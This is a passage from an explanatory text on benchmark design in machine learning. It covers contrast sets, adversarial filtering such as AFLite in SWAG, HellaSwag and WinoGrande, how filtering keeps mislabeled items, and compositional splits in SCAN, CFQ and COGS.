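The blind score was partly bound to fall, because the rules delete questions with typical answers, which are the answers a blind model gives. The comparison with random deletion is better evidence that the choice of questions matters. Even so, much of the blind score remained, at 32.0, and the gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores on the original. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap shrank by half a point.

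The algorithm should have had little to find in MMMU. Deleting 100 questions widened LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, while random deletions produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

The rules deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, leaving 54, but only 2% of the easy ones. The pruned test therefore covers some parts of spatial understanding much less than the original did, and Brown and colleagues released it as a separate test instead of a replacement. Pruning may also have introduced a new pattern, since a model could learn that typical sizes are now less likely to be right. The researchers did not repeat the stress test on the pruned version to check.

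There is also no single correct set of questions to delete. When the language model and the simpler statistical program each selected questions to remove from VSI-Bench, the two lists shared 68 questions out of 1,132.

### Changing the item

Items can also be edited, which adds material instead of removing it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that the people who designed a dataset slightly change some of its test items so that the correct answers also change. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Srikanth and Rudinger's altered premises follow the same idea. If changing one phrase makes a film review unfavourable, every other word appears once with each answer, so a system that relies on those words will get one version wrong.

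Adversarial examples do nearly the opposite of contrast sets, altering an item so that a system changes its answer even though the correct answer stays the same. They usually target a particular system, whereas contrast sets do not depend on any system's mistakes. Across ten language datasets, systems from 2020 scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Testers who suspect a particular shortcut can write items on which it fails. HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, targets the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. The rule works for many items in ordinary datasets, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." The researchers tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including one based on BERT. The systems were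 nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but when it did not, they were right less than 10% of the time in most categories, although guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy that far below chance is strong evidence that the systems were following the rule, because a system that merely found the sentences difficult would have been right more often.

GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular collection of word problems in school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

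GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. The solution method stays the same, so a system that understands the problem should do equally well on every version. But models' scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Another test added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. This lowered some models' scores by up to 65%. Familiarity with GSM8K cannot fully explain that drop, which suggests that those models had learned to use every number they were given.

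*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes seven kinds of changes to 1,600 common-sense questions in English and Chinese. In the original questions, the system chooses the most likely continuation of a short scene. The changes include rewording the scene, adding a fact that makes a different continuation right, and asking the system to identify the cause of an event or put sentences in order. People scored about 97% on the variants, slightly more than on the originals. Qwen-Max fell from 91% to 74%, and smaller models scored much lower. All 41 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures do not describe current systems.

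Rewording caused little trouble, but on the variants that asked what a person will *not* do, the average score was 9%, again well below chance. The models seem to have ignored the word "not", but the scoring method may also have contributed. In one testing condition, the researchers took each open-source model's answer to be the option to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The correct option in these variants was deliberately implausible, such as a woman at a barbell who "swings and lands in her arms", and such a phrase is improbable with or without "not" in the question.

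### When edits remove artifacts and when they add them

Edited items can have artifacts of their own. Gardner and colleagues extended their model of biased writers to show when this happens. In that model, a fraction r of the unfavourable reviews containing "amazing" never reach the dataset, so the word predicts a favourable verdict with probability 1/(2 − r). Now suppose that people edit reviews from this dataset and label the results afresh. For the edited reviews that contain "amazing", let e be the probability that the edit added the word, and s the probability that the edit changed the correct answer. If these events are independent,

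p(favourable | "amazing") = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

This equals 1/2, so that the word gives nothing away, in only three cases:

- r = 0, which means the original data had no bias.
- e = 1, which means the edit added every occurrence of the word. If that had to hold for all words, an edited review could keep none of its original text.
- s = 1/2, which means half of the edits change the answer.

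The last case is the only practical one. If r is 0.5, two thirds of the original reviews containing "amazing" are favourable. If editors leave the word in place and never change the verdict, the share among the edited reviews is still two thirds. If they always change the verdict, it becomes one third, which reverses the bias. If they change it half the time, the share is one half and the bias is removed.

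This is a problem for contrast sets, whose edits nearly always change the answer, when someone uses the edited items alone, for example as new training data. In a test that also includes the original reviews, the shares of two thirds and one third average to one half, so the word no longer helps predict the answer.

Gardner and colleagues compared the theory with two existing sets of edits. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median value of s across words was 0.43. Many words in the original questions predicted the answer, but almost none in the edited questions did so to a statistically detectable degree. For IMDB film reviews, every edit changed the verdict, and the edited reviews had about as many words that predicted the verdict as the originals did.

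The formula would have predicted a reversal for IMDB if editors had left the telltale words alone, but they probably replaced them. Someone who turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one is likely to change "amazing" to "dull", so the word and the verdict change together. This violates the assumption of independence, which Gardner and colleagues concede human editors cannot realistically meet. Editors can even introduce bias into unbiased data. If they always make a review unfavourable by inserting "not", that word will predict the answer in the edited set. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat their result as guidance, and recommend changing the answer about half the time, varying which words change, and checking the edited data for new correlations.

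Language models also introduce faults when they write or repair items. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker's checks for faulty writing to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, whose additional wrong options came from a language model. The share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about how much an element's atomic number changes, the correct answer was "zero", but "does not change" was listed as a wrong option. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct specific faults in TruthfulQA items, it left only 26% of the items free of faults and added a new fault to 56%.

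## Filtering out the items that models solve easily

In adversarial filtering, a designer trains a model on part of a dataset, finds which of the remaining items it answers easily, and replaces or deletes them. The designer doesn't need a list of suspected cues, so the method can catch patterns that are too weak or complicated for a person to notice. The pruning of VSI-Bench used this method. However, the designer can't tell from the model's answers alone whether an item contained a shortcut or was just easy, or whether an item the model got wrong is hard or has a wrong gold answer.

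### Replacing the wrong options

SWAG, a common-sense benchmark with 113,000 items, gives a system the start of a scene from a video's captions and four possible endings. If a woman sits down at a piano on stage, for example, the right ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings come from the real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A system could therefore do well by recognising machine-written text. To prevent this, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, generated 1,023 wrong endings for each scene and chose nine of them as follows:

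1. Divide the scenes at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. On the training scenes, train a discriminator, which is a model that tries to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test scene, find the wrong endings that the discriminator rates below the real one.
4. Replace two of these with unused endings that the discriminator rates higher.
5. Divide the scenes again and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

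The discriminator combined four small models that used only features of style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Style should not affect what happens next in a video, so any success with these features had to come from a shortcut. Filtering reduced the discriminator's accuracy from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then removed gibberish and checked the answers. People scored 88% on the finished benchmark, and the best systems of the time scored under 60%.

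BERT soon reached 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on altered versions of SWAG, where guessing gives 25%:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scene and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |

BERT could detect differences in style that the small discriminators had missed, so Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the discriminator. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's generator, because BERT could recognise even the most convincing ones. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a better language model. How well filtering works therefore depends on the quality of the candidates as well as on the discriminator.

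In HellaSwag, GPT wrote the wrong endings and BERT filtered them. The dataset also added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Human checking was essential. On the items from video captions, filtering alone had reduced people's accuracy to 60%, partly because some of the supposedly wrong endings were realistic. After workers replaced such endings, people scored 94% and BERT's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 50%, so faulty items had caused part of the difficulty that filtering created.

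### Deleting predictable items

Many datasets have no supply of spare options, and retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of compute. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to avoid both problems. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two words that might fill it. Workers wrote the items in pairs in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, the answer is "trophy" in "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large", but it becomes "suitcase" if "large" is changed to "small".

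AFLite first uses a language model, here RoBERTa, to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then trains only linear classifiers, which multiply these numbers by weights and add them up. For WinoGrande, the procedure was:

1. Train a linear classifier on 10,000 items chosen at random, and record its predictions for all the others.
2. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
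3. Give each item i the score

   p(i) = correct predictions of i when held out / all predictions of i when held out.

4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 are left.

Six items are enough to follow a round by hand. Suppose that the embedding is a single number and that the correct option is either the first or the second:

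| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct option | first | first | first | second | second | second |

Low numbers usually go with the first option, but C and D are exceptions. Each classifier trains on four items. It averages the numbers for each option, sets a cutoff halfway between the two averages, and predicts "first" below the cutoff and "second" above it. Six classifiers, each with a different pair held out, give these results:

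| Held out | Average for "first" | Average for "second" | Cutoff | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | Both wrong |
| A, E | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | Both right |
| B, F | 4.5 | 6 | 5.25 | Both right |
| A, F | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | Both right |
| C, E | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 | C wrong, E right |
| B, D | 4.5 | 9.5 | 7 | B right, D wrong |

A, B, E and F each score 2/2 = 1, and C and D score 0. If the algorithm can delete only two items per round, it deletes two of the four tied items, say A and F. Each option then has one low number and one high number, so the number no longer predicts the answer. Deleting all four at once would have left only C and D, where a high number means "first", so the shortcut would have worked in reverse. This is why AFLite deletes a small batch and then rescores the remaining items.

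The filtering left 12,282 of WinoGrande's roughly 44,000 items. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test and people 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that many deleted items could be solved by matching words with the same tone. In one, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting", and a system can get the answer by matching "exciting" with "loved" because both are positive. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, since knowing that people and animals like exciting things is arguably common sense. The deletions also left about a third of the remaining items without their partner, so the pairing no longer ensures that the other words in those items appear equally often with both answers.

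When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 items that had passed the filter, it scored no better than chance on the filtered test. It scored 74.7% on the same test when trained on 10,234 items chosen at random from the unfiltered collection. RoBERTa must have learned something from the deleted items that also works on the retained ones. That could be common sense, or a shortcut too complicated for a linear classifier to detect.

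### Evidence that filtering removes shortcuts

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to existing datasets. They describe its goal as finding, among all subsets of at least n items, the one whose answers are hardest to predict from the embeddings. Checking every subset is impossible, so AFLite approximates the best one by deleting the most predictable items first. On SNLI, it had these effects:

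| | Full dataset | Random training sample of the same size as the filtered set | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point fall. The hypothesis-only score fell by nearly as much as one could expect from the filter, but it stayed well above one third. Some of that excess may come from uneven labels, because the filtered set contains many more neutral items than contradictions. Human scores also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are easy for good reasons. In one deleted item, the model had to judge whether a little girl with a hat "is wearing a hat", and a test without such items under-represents the construct.

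A lower score could simply mean that the remaining items are strange. The better evidence for filtering comes from training on the filtered data and testing elsewhere. Le Bras and colleagues used HANS, the challenge set on which relying on word overlap gives wrong answers. They compared RoBERTa models trained on all of SNLI, on a filtered third of it, and on a random third:

| Type of overlap between the sentences | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
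|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete phrase of the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The filter did not use HANS, yet it reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut that HANS tests for. The last figure varied considerably between training runs, and filtering made little difference on most of the other language tests. The best model trained on filtered ImageNet data scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs. Training on a random sample of the same size gave 8.5%, and training on the full dataset gave 20.6%.

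They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The points formed concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and three quarters of them carried extra numbers that revealed the answer. In the version with the most widely separated circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a model able to learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. These results support the modest claim that filtering can remove some real shortcuts, including ones that nobody has identified, even though others remain.

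### People who write items until a model fails

Filtering can only select from existing material. For Adversarial NLI (Nie et al., 2020), crowdworkers instead wrote new inference items, saw a model's answers immediately, and had an incentive to make it fail. The model was BERT in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two. Before each round, the designers trained the model on SNLI, MultiNLI and the adversarial items collected so far. Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, extended this method so that collection could continue as models improved.

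Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On the items from the second and third rounds, most models were at chance and only the largest did better, so the items were hard even for models that had played no part in their creation. But RoBERTa, the model that the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored markedly below chance, so the items were unusually hard for it.

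Training on such data has had mixed results. Phang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on it did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on data from unrelated sources. In later work, models trained on items from many successive rounds did better. Training on only one or two rounds may teach a model about its predecessor's weaknesses without improving its general ability at the task.

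### What rising scores show

Later models raised scores on the filtered benchmarks from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Stronger models might be better at the task, but they might also use subtler cues, because a filter removes only the cues that its own discriminator can use.

BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG without seeing the scenes, which shows that it relied heavily on style. But it must also have had some relevant knowledge already, because it passed the previous best score of 59% after training on only 64 items, probably too few to learn much about patterns in the generated endings. A version of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag. That score is weak evidence that BERT failed to learn common sense, because the designers had selected HellaSwag's wrong endings for being convincing to BERT.

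HellaSwag's wrong endings fooled BERT in 2019, but many of them are obviously faulty to later models. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit all 10,042 items of the public validation set:

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Utterly implausible wrong options | 85.1% |
| Errors of grammar or spelling in the wrong options | 68.6% |
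| Errors of grammar or spelling in the correct option | 24.1% |
| More than one correct option | 8.0% |
| A different option is better than the gold answer | 1.1% |

HellaSwag's designers wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous, so implausibility is not in itself a fault. But a system can reject some of these endings without reading the scene, such as one that recommends improving a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". On a sample of items, Gemini's judgements matched people's about as well as people's judgements matched each other's.

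Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the scene. A model can use the scene and still choose the option it would have guessed without it, so the researchers' conclusion that the scene plays no decisive role in those cases is too strong. The accuracy figures are more informative. When Qwen 2.5 32B could compare all four options, it scored about 92% with the scene and 70% without. It could answer most items by a shortcut, but reading the scene still added 22 points.

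WinoGrande is less affected by this problem. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the sentence, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance. The options are single words, so their style can't reveal the correct answer. The rise to 90% is therefore better evidence of progress than the rise on HellaSwag, although cues within the sentences or memorised items could also have contributed.

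### The filter's own model is at a disadvantage

Suppose two models each solve 90% of a dataset, and their errors are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the items that the first model gets wrong, the first model will score 0% on the new test and the second will score 90%, although they are equally good. Actual filters are also biased against the model used for filtering, but less so, because AFLite scores items with simple classifiers and designers usually retrain the model before testing it.

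Phang and colleagues used each of their 18 models in turn to filter the test items of four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the results. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places and never rose. Models that share a base with the filter therefore look worse than their competitors for reasons unrelated to ability. The effect does not always change which model ranks first. BERT was the filter for HellaSwag and still had the best score when the dataset was released.

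The rankings also changed unpredictably from one filter to another, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

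Phang and colleagues recommend testing many kinds of model and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that did the filtering. They suggest that filtering with several models at once might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models. They also found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed, which may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering with several models would not solve that problem.

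### Why wrong answers survive

If an item's gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails the item. A designer who keeps only the items that models fail therefore keeps nearly all the items with wrong gold answers and discards most of the sound ones.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items, or 2%, have wrong gold answers and that the model happens to give those wrong answers 5% of the time. It fails the other 19. If it solves 90% of the 980 sound items, it fails 98, so 19 of the 117 retained items are wrong. In general, if w is the original share of wrong gold answers, g the rate at which the model matches them and a its accuracy on sound items, then

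share wrong after filtering = w(1 − g) / [w(1 − g) + (1 − w)(1 − a)].

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong items kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 90% | 98 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 19 | 66.0% |

The better the model used for filtering, the larger the share of mislabeled items among those that remain. In the last case, a system that answered every item correctly would score only 34%.

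Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which two separate groups had relabelled by hand. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the pictures that one ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong. By these figures, keeping only those 1,892 pictures would retain roughly one in five of the wrongly labelled pictures and about one in 60 of the others. Only 11% of the 1,892 are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item a designer would hope to find.

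The share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter filter halved the number of surviving pictures. This pattern also predicted the share for two groups of models that Guo had not used to estimate it, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate for other sets of pictures, where the strictest filters left an even higher share of wrong labels than it predicted.

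Published benchmarks have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard's designers kept pictures that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. About half came from ImageNet, and 32% of the ones Guo could check have no correct label. Correcting the labels made little difference to the results. When Guo counted an answer as correct only if it named an object in the picture, and excluded pictures containing none of ImageNet's categories, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The corrections removed some undeserved successes as well as undeserved failures.

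Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, also includes only questions that the leading models of the time failed. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions had correct answers and needed changes only to the explanation, which does not affect the score. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

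The revisions raised most models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, higher than its 43.3% on the whole revised exam. Those questions had apparently seemed hard because they were faulty. The experts used language models to check answers and suggest repairs, which could have favoured the answers that models tend to give, but people made the final decisions.

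It is unclear how many of the exam's errors are due to the filter. As the table shows, filtering strongly concentrates errors only when models can solve most of the original items. Questions at this level are also difficult for reviewers to check.

Careful checking after filtering can remove many of the wrongly labelled items. ImageNet-A's designers kept pictures that a classifier got wrong, then had people select clear photographs of single objects. One annotator working for Guo found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 pictures that could be judged, which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole, although another 60 were too unclear to judge. Guo also took 5,735 ImageNet pictures that most of the classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that showed just the labelled object according to both relabellings. Other models' average accuracy rose from 22% before this check to 44% after it, so the remaining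 pictures were still hard.

### Strengthening the bias instead

In 2023, Yuval Reif and Roy Schwartz proposed almost the reverse of filtering. Schwartz and Stanovsky had already argued that balancing a dataset completely would leave nothing to learn. Since some biases will always remain, Reif and Schwartz suggested strengthening them in the training data and testing on the exceptions. In the six-item example, a system would train on A, B, E and F, where low numbers always mean "first", and be tested on C and D. If it relied on the number, it would get both wrong.

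Such bias-amplified splits require no new items, and Reif and Schwartz found them considerably harder for models than the original splits. They show whether a system can avoid a shortcut that works on most of its training data, which a filtered dataset partly conceals by removing items that the shortcut solves. But if the training data contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut, they give the system little basis for learning the intended rule instead, so failure may reflect the data more than what the system could learn. A designer who finds the exceptions by looking for items that a biased model gets wrong will also collect items whose gold answers are wrong, and has to check for these in the same way.

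## Holding out combinations that never appear in training

In a compositional split, every part of a test item appears in the training data, but certain combinations of parts appear only in the test. For example, a system learns "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", and then has to carry out "jump twice". The designer decides in advance which combinations to hold out, so this method doesn't need the model that filtering uses to find items a shortcut cannot solve.

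Holding out combinations prevents a system from passing by memorising them. If "jump twice" is held out, a system that has stored every training command with its answer has no entry for it, and one that copies the answer to the most similar stored command will give the answer for "walk twice" instead. But if a single word is enough to predict the answer in training, it will usually be enough in the test too. A program could also pass by storing the pattern "X twice" and inserting whatever action goes with X. Whether that is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. The pattern is a fair account of what "twice" means in these commands, but it would not help anyone understand "twice as far".

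### SCAN

The best-known compositional splits come from SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The commands use 13 English words, and each has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump around right", for instance, means turning right and jumping, four times over. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard technology for machine translation. They divided the commands in several ways:

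| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

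The random split was easy because its test commands recombined large pieces already seen in training. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. Even when the training set held just 2% of the commands, every simple command in the test (one without "and" or "after") had occurred in training.

The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ by 89 points, although the two experiments look the same. Turning left is also part of the answer to "walk left" and many other training commands, so the networks were trained on examples that combine it with other actions. Jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump". A designer who holds out a combination therefore has to check for it in the training answers as well as the training questions.

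The networks that passed the "turn left" test still made odd errors. In a typical run, one network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Someone who understood the words would not make that mistake, which can't be seen from the score of 90%.

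The "jump" test may have been unfair to the network. Lake and Baroni expected people to find it easy, but they conceded that a network that has seen "jump" only on its own may lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. When they added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could learn to combine the word with others, but it needed many examples when one should have been enough. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up from the same research group, avoided the problem by holding out new arrangements of words that each appeared in many other training commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks still did not learn compositionally.

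### CFQ and the divergence formula

Holding out one verb, or every long command, tests only the kind of novelty that the designer thought of. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure novelty across all combinations at once. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The system must translate each question into a database query. If the training questions include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?"

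A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The rules are the parts, which Keysers and colleagues call atoms. The ways in which rules fit together within a question are the combinations, or compounds. A good split keeps the parts about equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible. They measure both with the same formula:

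divergence = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

Here p is the share of a part (or combination) in the training data, q is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all parts (or combinations). The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if training and test have nothing in common.

For parts, α is 0.5. Suppose there are only two parts, equally common in training, so p = (0.5, 0.5), but one makes up 90% of the test, so q = (0.9, 0.1). The sum is √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.671 + 0.224 = 0.894, and the divergence is about 0.11. Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02 for parts, so they would reject this split.

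For combinations, α is 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. Three cases show the difference:

| Training shares | Test shares | Divergence, α = 0.5 | Divergence, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In the second row, half of the test examples have a combination that never appears in training. In the third row, that combination makes up 1% of the training data, which cuts the divergence from 0.46 to 0.13 when α is 0.1, but only from 0.29 to 0.23 when α is 0.5.

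To build a split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets. It adds questions one at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences close to their targets, and sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. The hardest splits had a divergence of 0.02 for parts and about 0.7 for combinations.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions each. One was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. All three scored above 97% on a random split and between 15% and 19% on the hardest splits. Accuracy fell steadily as the combinations in the test set diverged further from those in training. This divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. This is good evidence that new combinations, not just longer questions, caused these networks to fail.

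The split does not remove other cues, so the designers had to deal with those separately. For yes-or-no questions, they chose at random between a version answered "yes" and one answered "no", so that the form of the question would not reveal the answer. Changing the task can reintroduce a shortcut. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a task of judging whether a query is right for a question. The wrong queries had to include plausible mistakes made by trained models. Without them, the task became too easy and probably did not require combining anything, even on a split with new combinations.

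### COGS

SCAN's commands cover very little English grammar. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) covers more, using generated English sentences that a system must translate into logical formulas. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs only once in training, as the subject of a sentence ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

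Networks trained on COGS scored 96–99% on new sentences of the same kinds as the training data, but only 16–35% on sentences with combinations held out of training. Copies of a network that differed only in their random seed scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on the held-out combinations varied by 6–8 points. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers.

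Putting a familiar word into a familiar structure, as with the hedgehog, was much easier than combining structures. One structural test uses phrases such as "the cake on the plate" as subjects, though they occur only as objects in training. Another uses clauses nested up to 12 deep, after training on clauses nested no more than two deep. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that the word-level cases amount to filling fixed templates, a shortcut that "jump twice" also allows. A system can therefore have a high average over all 21 cases mainly because it fills templates well.

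Low scores on COGS are also open to doubt, because a system may fail for reasons other than an inability to combine meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect the results. For example, COGS labels each person or thing by its position in the sentence. A deeply nested sentence is long, so its formula needs position numbers higher than any in training, and a system could work out the meaning and still fail to write them. Messick's term for this is construct-irrelevant difficulty.

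### How later systems passed

Researchers soon raised the scores, by methods that provide very different evidence about the capability.

One approach was to build the missing ability into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles word order and word meaning separately, so that it can use a new verb in a pattern learned from old ones. It did substantially better on "jump" than earlier recurrent networks. But *-CFQ* (2020) cites evidence that networks designed for compositional generalisation also lose accuracy on CFQ as the combinations become less familiar. Lake and Baroni had warned in the original paper that ad hoc copying mechanisms might solve SCAN without helping on other problems. Designs that succeed on one held-out verb but fail on a broader mixture of new combinations seem to be fitted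 to that particular split.

Data augmentation adds artificial training examples. In 2020, Jacob Andreas published a method that swaps fragments of text which occur in similar surroundings. It can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice", and it raised accuracy on the "jump" split from almost zero to 87%. The method is useful for training, but the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the network can recombine words itself, because the program that made the swaps had already added those combinations to the training data.

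Large language models passed SCAN with least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. The prompt contains worked examples that divide a long command into shorter ones, solve those and build up the answer. With 14 examples, an OpenAI model scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the one for length. When the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without this division, it scored 16%. The model could apply the rules, but the human-written examples supplied the plan for combining them. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included its commands.

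Lake and Baroni's own answer was meta-learning, which they suggested in the first SCAN paper and tested in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each language from a few examples. Its error rate was below 1% on "jump" and on the word-level cases of COGS, but it failed completely on SCAN's length split and on the structural cases of COGS.

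Of these four results, the last is the best evidence of a general skill, since the network learned to use new words in languages that were new to it. But it had been trained to generalise in exactly this way, and the skill did not extend to longer or more complex structures. "Compositional generalisation" may be several abilities, and a split tests only some of them. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compared several benchmarks of this kind and found that scores depend strongly on the task and dataset. A designer who wants to claim that a system has the general capability should therefore test it on splits it was not designed for. Keysers and colleagues add that researchers should not tune a network's settings on items that are novel in the same way as the test items, because that also fits the system to the split.

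### What pretraining does to the method

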